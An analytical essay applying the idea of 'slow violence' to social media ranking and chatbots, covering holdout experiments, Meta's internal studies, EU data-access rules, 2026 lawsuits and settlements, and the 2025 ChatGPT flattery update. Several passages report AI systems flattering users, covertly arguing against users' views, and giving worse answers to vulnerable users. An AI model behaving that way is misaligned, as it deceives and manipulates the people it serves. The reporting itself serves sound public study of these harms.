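Former slaves founded Freetown, a small settlement on the Mississippi in Louisiana, in 1872. An 85-mile stretch of the river has 136 petrochemical plants and seven refineries, and some residents and activists call the area Cancer Alley. Davies (2019), in *Slow violence and toxic geographies*, describes research there between 2016 and 2018. One resident, whom Davies calls Daisy, had lived in Freetown for seven decades, on land her family had owned since 1878. By the time of the research, 118 large storage tanks stood within two miles of her home. She said the air was sometimes so full of gas that people could hardly breathe, and that the grass no longer turned as green.

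Her neighbours described dying trees, vegetables that would not sprout, and birds and frogs that had disappeared. Some showed Davies cracks around their doorframes, which they blamed on pile-driving and buried pipelines. Davies calls these "slow observations" and argues that the slowness of the harm makes them possible, because people who stay in one place for decades can compare the place now with how they remember it. As a visitor, Davies often could not see the changes that residents described.

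Davies therefore asks, "out of sight to whom?" Residents said that the chemical companies and environmental regulators frequently ignored their complaints. In 2016 a university law clinic argued that a proposed methanol plant would disproportionately affect African Americans, who make up about 95% of the people in and around Freetown, but the plant still got its permits. Nixon thinks slow violence goes unchecked partly because it lacks arresting stories. Davies thinks Freetown has plenty of them, but that they "do not count" because the people who tell them are poor and black.

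Someone who has gardened on the same plot for fifty years can give good evidence that frogs have disappeared, but cannot tell whether a neighbour's cancer came from the nearby industrial plant, since cancer is common everywhere. Davies accepts that the health effects are contested. If officials believed the residents, they would have reason to investigate, though they might find another cause.

### What users notice

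Users of feeds also notice a good deal. In a survey by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users said that the political posts the algorithm chose made them feel worse about the other side, and many smartphone owners in *Digital Addiction* set limits on their own screen time. Like the residents of Freetown, users may complain to a company and get no answer.

A gradual change in one's own opinions is harder to notice than a change in one's surroundings. Daisy could compare her garden with the one she remembered, but someone who has grown more worried about crime over two years has no such record of how they used to feel. The worry also feels justified by everything they have chosen to watch.

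In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 48% of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said this about themselves. The survey doesn't show whether teenagers overlook harm to themselves or are right about their own lives and repeat what they have heard about everyone else's.

The people most affected by a chatbot's flattery may be the least likely to report it, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering version. But people do sometimes notice this kind of influence. Voters whose assistant secretly argued against their views on basic income rated it as slightly more biased, and a few Claude users later regretted messages it had written for them.

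Freetown's residents breathe the same air and can compare what they notice. Users in what Teo calls personalised silos see different feeds, so they cannot easily tell what is unusual about their own. A parent or friend may notice that someone has changed without knowing what that person has been shown.

People's reports about themselves can also exaggerate harm, as Anderson and Wood found with Instagram users who thought they were addicted. Davies's objection therefore applies well to users who know something is wrong and cannot get a company to take them seriously. Users whose new opinions feel like their own have nothing to report, so finding harm among them requires comparing groups of people, which the companies can do.

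### How a holdout group works

An oil company that wanted to count the illnesses around its plants would have to find and examine the neighbours. A platform already records which posts it showed each user and how the user responded. It can also change what millions of people see and compare them with other users. But these records show exposure, not injury, so the platform would still have to ask users about their wellbeing.

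A holdout group is a set of users whom a company keeps on an older or unranked version of its product. A holdout that measured harm could work as follows:

1. The company picks, say, 1% of accounts at random.
2. It leaves those accounts on the present version of the feed for a year, while everybody else receives each new version.
3. Every month it records what people in both groups watched, whom they followed and how often they came back, and sends the same questions about mood, sleep and loneliness to a random sample of each.
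4. It subtracts one group's average from the other's. Only chance decided who was in which group, so a difference too large for chance must come from the year's changes to the feed.
5. At the end, it moves some of the other users back to the old version and keeps asking. If their answers return to the level of the holdout group, the effect was reversible. If they stay different, some of it has lasted.

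Companies already run experiments like this to measure use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the gap persisted for months or years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a "minimal integrity holdout" at Facebook, in which a random group saw a feed ranked with fewer measures of quality.

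The numbers of people involved can be enormous. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a test on the Chinese app WeChat with 667,206 users in one group and 665,830 in the other, to find out whether a small addition to the search box made people use search more. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), the smallest difference that two equal groups can reliably detect is roughly:

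difference in SD = √(15.7 / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group who answer. With 665,000 answers per group, a company could detect a difference in mood of 0.005 SD, a twelfth of the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks. It could therefore detect a harm of half an SD to one user in a hundred. If only one person in twenty answered, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 0.02 SD, and the company would miss that harm. It could still look separately at users who watched a lot of dieting videos before the test, among whom the effect should be larger.

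A test's length matters as well as its size. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on how many people open the app each day takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures 29% of the total and a three-month test 88%. Some effects change direction. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. At Meta, one change at first reduced the time people spent but had increased it a year later.

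There is evidence from inside the industry that some effects of ranking are delayed and build up, as Nixon's concept of slow violence requires. But these are effects on use, which are not necessarily harms, since people may come back more often because a feed has improved.

A year-long holdout would leave other things unknown. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that quitting after years of use is different from never having joined, and the same problem applies to a holdout made up of existing users. Even on an unranked feed, they see posts from accounts that the algorithm once led them to follow, as Milli and colleagues warn. Starting with new accounts would avoid this, but the influence of friends is harder to remove. A teenager in the holdout group still goes to school with people who see the ordinary feed, so the comparison would miss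 any harm that reaches everyone in the school. And if more people leave the unranked feed than the ordinary one, those who remain to answer a survey a year later may not be typical of the group that started.

### What companies found and did not publish

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts filed a brief quoting internal Meta documents. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the documents describe a 2020 study, code-named Project Mercury, that Meta scientists ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work, blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" and did not publish them. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect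 on social comparison. Another compared silence about the findings to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, Stone called the study a 2019 pilot and said the people who felt better after a break were those who already thought Facebook was bad for them. According to Fast Company, Meta had hoped to overcome such "expectation effects" and thought it had failed.

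The objection is reasonable, since people know when they have left Facebook. But the people Stone describes may have felt better because they expected to, or because they were right that Facebook was bad for them. Davies would ask why the company assumed the first. Allcott and colleagues reduced the effect of expectations by having both of their groups leave for at least a week, and still found a small improvement in mood. A holdout would reduce it further, because users do not usually know which version of a feed they have. Only Meta can run a holdout on that scale, so it had a better method available if it doubted Mercury's.

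Mercury adds little to what is known about the size of the harm, because the reported quotations include no effect sizes and the underlying documents were not public when the brief was filed. It matters as evidence of what Meta knew. According to the filing, the company told Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Other internal research bears more directly on who is harmed. Reuters reported in October 2025 on a study in which Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then examined what Instagram had shown them. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of what they saw was close to the subject of eating disorders, compared with 3.3% among the others. The researchers said they could not tell whether the material made teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had looked for it. The result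 matches Firullo's account of her own Instagram feed. Outsiders could not have obtained this result without the company's records.

Companies have also kept quiet about whether their remedies work. Cutler (2026), in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion*, reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted in court to promoting safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had adopted them in early tests.

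### What outsiders can obtain

Researchers used to get much of their data free from the platforms. Twitter withdrew its free service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers apply to the company itself for public posts, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. For anything else they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and passes on the request. The Weizenbaum Institute says requests through the regulator can cover internal documents and the history of what a system recommended to people. Researchers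 could use these to compare what happened to users who saw different content.

The second route opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said regulators had approved none of them. Applicants need strict data security and must apply separately for each platform. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' own experiments. Those results would help a great deal where a holdout exists, but a right to see data does not let anyone order a new experiment.

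Access to public data depends on the company. In another post, Bruns cites figures showing that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The Commission has fined X over its obligations on public data.

Chatbots are only beginning to come under these rules. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The EU classed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots. It is still unclear how much researchers will learn about conversations that involve no searching.

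In the United States, Meta's proposed August 2026 settlement with the states would give an independent auditor access to raw data and internal documents. The public would get summaries of the findings (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute objects that parents would be unlikely to see the data and judge for themselves. The auditor's job is to check that Meta keeps its promises, not to measure whether teenagers are better off. IAPP reports that Meta would also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent. These users may differ from those who refuse.

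### Who bears the psychological cost

Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the EU preliminarily found that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use, "particularly among children and vulnerable adults". Age and illness are different from the poverty that distinguishes Nixon's victims, and the evidence for each also differs.

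*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben and colleagues, 2022) examined differences by age, using surveys of 17,409 people in Britain aged 10 to 21. Heavier use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, for boys aged 14 and 15, and for both at 19. These are associations and have the same weaknesses as the cohort studies described earlier. On prior illness, the Instagram study shows that teenagers who already felt bad saw about three times as much risky material, but it does not show how much worse they felt as a result.

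The evidence on income is thinner. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found signs that Facebook's arrival at American colleges harmed students more if they were likely to compare badly with their peers, including those from poorer backgrounds. But Facebook arrived before ranked feeds existed, and few American college students are poor by Nixon's standards.

There is little evidence of any kind from poorer countries. Ghai and colleagues (2023), in *Lack of Sample Diversity in Research on Adolescent Depression and Social Media Use*, reviewed 34 articles and found that more than 70% of studies examined people in the global North. Heavier use was associated with more depression in those studies, while studies in the global South found no significant link. Social media may do less harm in poorer countries, or there may be too few good studies to detect the harm.

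Chatbots may also serve disadvantaged people worse because they adapt their answers to the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models by giving them invented descriptions of the person asking. Answers tended to be less accurate when the description suggested poor English, little schooling or a home outside the United States. The experiment shows that adapting to users can disadvantage some of them, and a user who sees only their own answers would not know. However, an inaccurate answer is different from gradual persuasion, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

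### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The clearest inequality between countries is in protection from incitement. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that 87% of Facebook's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation was set aside for the United States, although North America had only about 10% of its daily users. That is roughly sixty times as much per user as elsewhere. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers. Reuters reported the same year that in 2020 Facebook had no software to detect misinformation in Burmese, or hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages.

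Facebook was the main source of news for many people in Myanmar in 2017, when the army began attacks that drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Reuters later found that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", but it left open how far posts had led to violence and called for an independent examination of that question. Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

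In October 2021, during the war in Tigray, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, and made accusations against him. Gunmen killed him outside his home that November. His son, who says he had reported the posts to Facebook, has sued Meta in Kenya.

These deaths are violence in the ordinary sense, since they happened on particular dates and the killers made their own decisions. They are a different kind of harm from a fall of 0.06 SD in the mood of American adults, so the two cannot be added together. The posts were also often written to incite hatred, whereas the psychological harms described earlier can arise from recipes and exercise videos. In both cases, a company ranked posts by expected response and decided how much to spend on checking the results.

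### Whether the term needs colonial inequality

Davies argues that using the term "slow violence" without attending to its structural foundations is "an impoverishment of the concept". Rich countries can send toxic waste to poor ones because the people there have less power to refuse it, and companies could build around Freetown for much the same reason. If the term leaves out this unequal power, it means any harm that takes a long time, which "cumulative harm" would describe just as well.

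Other geographers have taken the term well beyond pollution in former colonies. In *Representing Slow Violence and Resistance*, Cahill and Pain (2019) introduce feminist and anti-racist work on policing in New York, former coalfields in Britain, and young Americans who care for relatives. They also mention a study of online bullying, which found that people treated what happens on a screen as separate from what happens to a body. Davies cites work on the loss of housing and on the removal of Indigenous children from their families in Canada.

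The two positions conflict less than they seem to. These geographers have applied the term "slow violence" to new places and kinds of injury, but most of the people in their examples were already disadvantaged because of race, class or sex before the harm began. Their work is a precedent for studying harm in rich countries and on screens, though not for applying the term to everyone who owns a phone.

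Cahill and Pain also ask "slow to whom?", and suggest that some violence is better described as latent, with quiet periods between eruptions. This description fits Myanmar, where hateful posts had circulated for years before the attacks of 2017. Myanmar fits Nixon's definition only in part, because the burden was as unequal as in any of his examples but the killing was sudden and visible to the whole world. Psychological harm, by contrast, may well be slow and hard to see, but the evidence that it falls mainly on poor people is weak.

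Better data could change this, but people in poorer countries have the least access to it. Researchers outside Europe can apply for data under Article 40, but only to study risks to the EU. A researcher in Addis Ababa could request data to study how Facebook's feed affects people in Dublin, but not how it affects people in Ethiopia.

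## Tracing the harm to a design decision

The people Facebook's feed may harm live all over the world, and any harm builds up over thousands of ordinary moments that few of them will remember. But one company, Meta, decides what the feed's ranking software should aim for, records what each user saw and did next, and can change the software overnight. Researchers studying the feed in Dublin and Addis Ababa therefore both need data from Meta.

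In Nixon's cases, the harm appears long after its cause. A child in Bien Hoa falls ill decades after the spraying ended. By contrast, a feed that harmed somebody at thirteen is usually still running when she sues at twenty, and the company that owns it still has engineers and records. Some of the evidence is still hard to recover, because the company will have changed the software many times in those seven years, and only its own archives can show which version she used.

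### Parfit's harmless torturers

A feed influences people in steps so small that no single step seems worth blaming anyone for. The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of harm in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim and a machine whose switch the torturer turns a thousand times in a day. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain, and the torturer has clearly done something terrible.

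In Parfit's next version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, since every machine still receives a thousand turns, but no individual torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these people the harmless torturers, and thinks they act just as wrongly as before.

Parfit gives two reasons for that conclusion. The first is that pain can get slightly worse without the sufferer noticing, so a torturer who adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's pain has done real harm. The second, for readers who reject the first, is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, if the person acting knows about the other acts.

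A company that runs a feed resembles the torturer before the change, because its software delivers all the turns of the switch to every user. The company can say that one more video makes no difference to anyone, but it supplied all the other videos too.

Parfit's example undercuts the excuse that each act is too small to matter, but it doesn't prove that personalised persuasion injures anyone. Parfit stipulates that the torturers' small acts add up, whereas the experiments on persuasion found that much of each influence fades. His torturers also want their victims to suffer, while a company running a platform wants engagement and may gain nothing from users' distress.

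Individual employees can still excuse themselves by saying that their own change did no noticeable harm. One team sends slightly more notifications, another starts the next video a second sooner, and each team's test shows a small rise in use and no detectable harm. Every engineer could be like one of Parfit's harmless torturers, whose separate acts make no perceptible difference to the victim's pain. The company can't use this excuse because it employs them all, and it can measure the combined effect of their changes by keeping a holdout group of users who don't receive them.

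### Users, creators and advertisers

Platforms can reply that they do not act alone. Users choose what to watch, creators film the dieting videos, and advertisers pay for the attention the videos hold.

A creator's position is like that of a harmless torturer. She adds one smoothie recipe to a viewer's day and would change almost nothing by deleting it. But on Parfit's account her act is wrong only if she knows about the set of acts it belongs to, and she doesn't know that this viewer has already watched forty such videos. The platform does know, or could easily find out. Advertisers know roughly what they are paying for, but hardly any could change Meta's behaviour by leaving. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

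The users' part is harder to dismiss, because without their clicks the software would have nothing to personalise. An adult who sees what a feed is doing to him and keeps scrolling bears some responsibility, though a child of eleven bears much less. In either case, the platform's responsibility does not shrink with each additional contributor. Parfit rejects the idea that each person's part in a joint effect is the total divided by the number of people involved.

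### Three meanings of "cause"

Someone who says that Instagram caused a girl's depression may mean that Instagram makes people depressed in general, that it made this girl depressed, or that one of its features did. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

American courts distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of illness at all, from specific or individual causation, whether it caused this claimant's illness. The distinction has decided toxic exposure cases. American veterans sued the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, who settled with most of them for $180 million in 1984. Some veterans stayed out of the settlement, and the next year Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed their claims because they had not shown that the herbicide had caused their own illnesses.

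Statistics can give a rough answer about one person:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

RR is the relative risk, the risk of illness among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. If exposure doubles the risk, half of the exposed people who fall ill would have fallen ill anyway, and the formula gives 0.5. Some American courts therefore look for a relative risk above 2 when a claimant has little other evidence about his own case.

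The average effects of social media are far below that level. If 10 in every 100 adults would have seriously low mood without Facebook, and using Facebook lowers everybody's mood by the 0.06 SD that Allcott and colleagues measured, the number rises to about 11 in 100, assuming mood follows a bell curve. The chance that Facebook accounts for any particular one of those 11 cases is then about one in ten. In the cohort study of American children, those whose use became increasingly compulsive had two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If compulsive use caused the whole difference, the probability that it accounts for any particular case among them would be 50% to 67%, but the study could not establish that it did.

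A claimant can add evidence of her own, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she lost her phone. She also has a record of her exposure, because a platform's logs can show how long she scrolled on a given night and what appeared on her screen. Nobody in Bien Hoa had a record of every duck and fish they ate. But a doctor cannot tell by examining a depressed teenager whether Instagram, or anything else, caused her depression. Some other illnesses are easier to trace. A doctor who finds mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, can be fairly confident that the patient once breathed in asbestos.

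Evidence that an app causes harm doesn't show which feature is responsible. Agent Orange was a mixture of two herbicides, and chemists traced the dioxin to the manufacture of one of them. An app's features leave no chemical trace, and their effects depend on each other, since autoplay matters more when the next video is hard to resist. A platform can test autoplay by switching it off for a million randomly chosen users and seeing what happens to them. Outsiders mostly have studies that removed the whole app, apart from the experiment on X, which isolated ranking. There is therefore least public evidence about individual features, which the recent lawsuits blame.

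### From years of scrolling to a design claim

The lawsuits focus on features partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who sued Instagram over ten thousand dieting videos would probably lose, and most of the videos would be lawful anyway.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) opened another route for plaintiffs. Snapchat offered a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo or video, and two families whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the parents' case proceed because they blamed Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted. Later plaintiffs applied the same reasoning to harm that, unlike the crash, had no specific date. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*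 describes plaintiffs who say that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and damaged their mental health.

This changes what a claimant has to prove. She argues that the company decided to build a feed with no stopping point, that it knew or should have known the risk to children, and that it could have built something safer. She can then present her years of scrolling as the consequence of that decision, without having to identify the post that hurt her or the day her use became harmful. A practical alternative is easy to describe, because the company can usually offer the same app with autoplay off or with posts in chronological order. Lawyers for people living near a chemical plant seldom have such a simple remedy to propose.

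Two legal theories can support this argument. Strict product liability concerns whether the product was defective, and negligence concerns whether the company took reasonable care. Under negligence, a California jury decides whether carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the injury, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. A jury can therefore find for a claimant even if troubles at home or school also contributed, and it does not have to decide that social media harms most of its users.

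### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the jurors found that both companies had made their services addictive by design, and that this had damaged a young woman's health. The companies asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026), but the judge refused in June. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

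The jury heard evidence about one person's life and concluded that the design of these apps had contributed substantially to her injuries. The verdict is useful because population studies cannot examine an individual history, but it adds little to what researchers know about other users.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each violation. The state did not have to trace an injury in any particular child, because the penalties punish a company's conduct. The case was also largely about Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators, so the verdict is weak evidence about gradual harm from ranking. In August the court also issued an abatement order, which requires a defendant to help repair a harm to the public. According to PPC Land, the order required Meta to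 pay $567 million and to limit under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day.

Another trial, in a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland on 18 August. Bansal and Hendrix report that it was due to last through October. Eight days after it opened, Meta settled with more than fifty attorneys general for up to about $17 billion, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, entered the agreement as a court judgment the same day. Meta admitted nothing. The settlement did not end the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

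Most of the terms concern particular design choices. Teenagers will get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to looser limits. Meta must hide like counts, disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. It must also let them choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default home screen.

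One clause of the agreement comes close to a legal definition of incremental harm. It requires Meta to keep measures that interrupt repeated exposure to "Sensitive Aggregate Content", which includes posts about nutrition, personal fitness achievements, muscular bodies and living with emotional distress. PPC Land sums up the category as "Individually acceptable, harmful in volume." Firullo's smoothie recipes would fall into this category. The clause may change less than it seems to, because Meta says Instagram already has these measures.

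The agreement doesn't settle which features cause the harm. The negotiators seem to have restricted most of the features that critics complain about without deciding how much each one matters. Time spent on messages, or on videos of at least 22 minutes, doesn't count towards the two hours. This gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos, although nobody has shown that these are safer.

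They also dealt with competition from other apps. The people in the deactivation experiment who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so a limit on Meta alone may send teenagers to TikTok. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, Meta's will tighten to an hour per app, and the states may then receive about $5 billion of the money that depends on rivals joining. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". He may be right about teenagers' screen time, but that is a poor excuse for doing nothing. Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Both helped to kill him, even though neither could have saved him by not shooting.

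A second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict, so it did not show whether another jury would agree with the first. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that they blamed Snapchat's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026), and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* confirms that the settlements came before the parties had finished choosing a jury.

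Settlements are hard to interpret as evidence that an app injured the plaintiff, because a company may pay for reasons that don't depend on whether it did. The company may expect to lose, or it may want to avoid a trial that would put its internal documents in the news. It may also want to avoid another verdict that would raise the cost of resolving thousands of other claims.

### Design or speech

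Critics of these suits say that claims about design are often really claims about speech. They argue that infinite scroll through an empty feed would hurt nobody, so if a girl became ill from what she saw, other people's posts did the harm. A court that makes the platform pay for that harm will, in their view, push it to suppress lawful posts. The First Amendment would protect a newspaper that printed a dieting column every day, they say, even if some readers took the column too seriously.

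Gonzalez Rogers accepted part of this objection in 2023, when she reviewed the families' claims feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and about filters that alter a person's appearance. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because a platform could fix these only by publishing less of what users post. The judgment she signed in 2026 still includes default time limits because Meta agreed to them.

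Other courts have been less receptive. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not bar that state's design claims against Meta. In August a federal judge held, in a case about a California law on design for children, that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The US Supreme Court has not settled whether algorithmic feeds are protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as expression when the platform applies its own content standards, but left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour.

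The free-speech objection is weak against some features. Hiding a like count removes nobody's post, and a notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever it contains. The objection is stronger against ranking, because ranking chooses which speech each person sees, and personalised persuasion depends largely on ranking. The best answer is that the claim concerns the sequence of posts rather than any single post. A newspaper prints the same column for everyone and cannot tell which readers have stopped eating, whereas a platform may have data suggesting that a user has, and could space out the videos it shows that user without removing any. Spacing them out would still change what the user sees, so a court that regards the order of posts as the platform's own speech could reject this answer.

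### Design duties in the European Union

European regulators can act on the same designs without proving that they injured a particular person. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", which include serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The European Commission has to show that a company such as TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it.

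The Commission has used these duties three times against features that encourage long or repetitive viewing. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses Meta of disregarding information about how long minors use the apps at night, and of offering time limits that teenagers can easily dismiss. It proposes that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The change to the recommender goes beyond the American settlement because it concerns what the ranking software is designed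 to achieve for users of every age.

The third finding, in November, comes closest to Nixon's idea of harm that accumulates. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads the feed to show more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that this exposure may be harmful even when every video complies with TikTok's rules.

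TikTok had already described the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, where it calls it "Concentrated Content". Its main remedy is software that avoids recommending a run of similar videos on such themes. Isola finds two gaps in the assessment. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. It also claims that only a medium risk remains, but supports this with figures for videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The software deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so the removal figures cannot show whether people still receive runs of sad videos. TikTok could count those runs and report whether they have become rarer.

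All three findings are preliminary. Each company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Meta said that the July findings took too little account of what it had done to protect teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable and the announcement as partly strategic and symbolic. Meta could argue, for example, that Article 35 obliges it to reduce a risk effectively but lets it choose how.

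New legislation may make the obligation more explicit. Two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the Act would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act proposal on 11 November 2026, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by the following day.

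### The AI Act's test of significant harm

The EU's AI Act goes further than the DSA and bans some manipulation outright. Article 5, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise would not have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The distortion of behaviour can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot avoid the ban by saying it only wanted engagement.

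Cumulative harm counts under the Act. The preamble refers to harms that "may be accumulated over time" in its discussion of exploited vulnerabilities. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices include cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors for judging whether harm is significant. An injury that grew over three years could therefore qualify even if the harm done on any single day would not.

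Proving such a case would still be difficult. A regulator would need to identify a manipulative technique, and the preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising is not one in itself. It would also have to connect the technique to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, which would be easier for a chatbot that talks a lonely man into emptying his savings than for a feed that leaves a million people slightly more anxious. The Act recognises significant harm to a group as well as to a person, so a regulator could argue that small injuries to a million people are together significant. The company might answer, as Parfit's torturers do, that none of the million could feel the difference.

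## Model failures that have a date, and why the concept does not fit them

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users so openly that they could notice the change. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. This was a discrete model failure, meaning harmful behaviour that investigators can tie to a particular version of a model and to particular outputs or dates. Slow violence, as Nixon describes it, has no release date, and the officials who ordered the spraying in Vietnam could not have undone the damage in a day.

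Lawsuits over suicides and delusions that followed conversations with chatbots are harder to classify. Many of the people involved had talked to a chatbot for months, but a log records the time of each reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which used several reward signals to score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The outcome depends on how much weight each signal is given.

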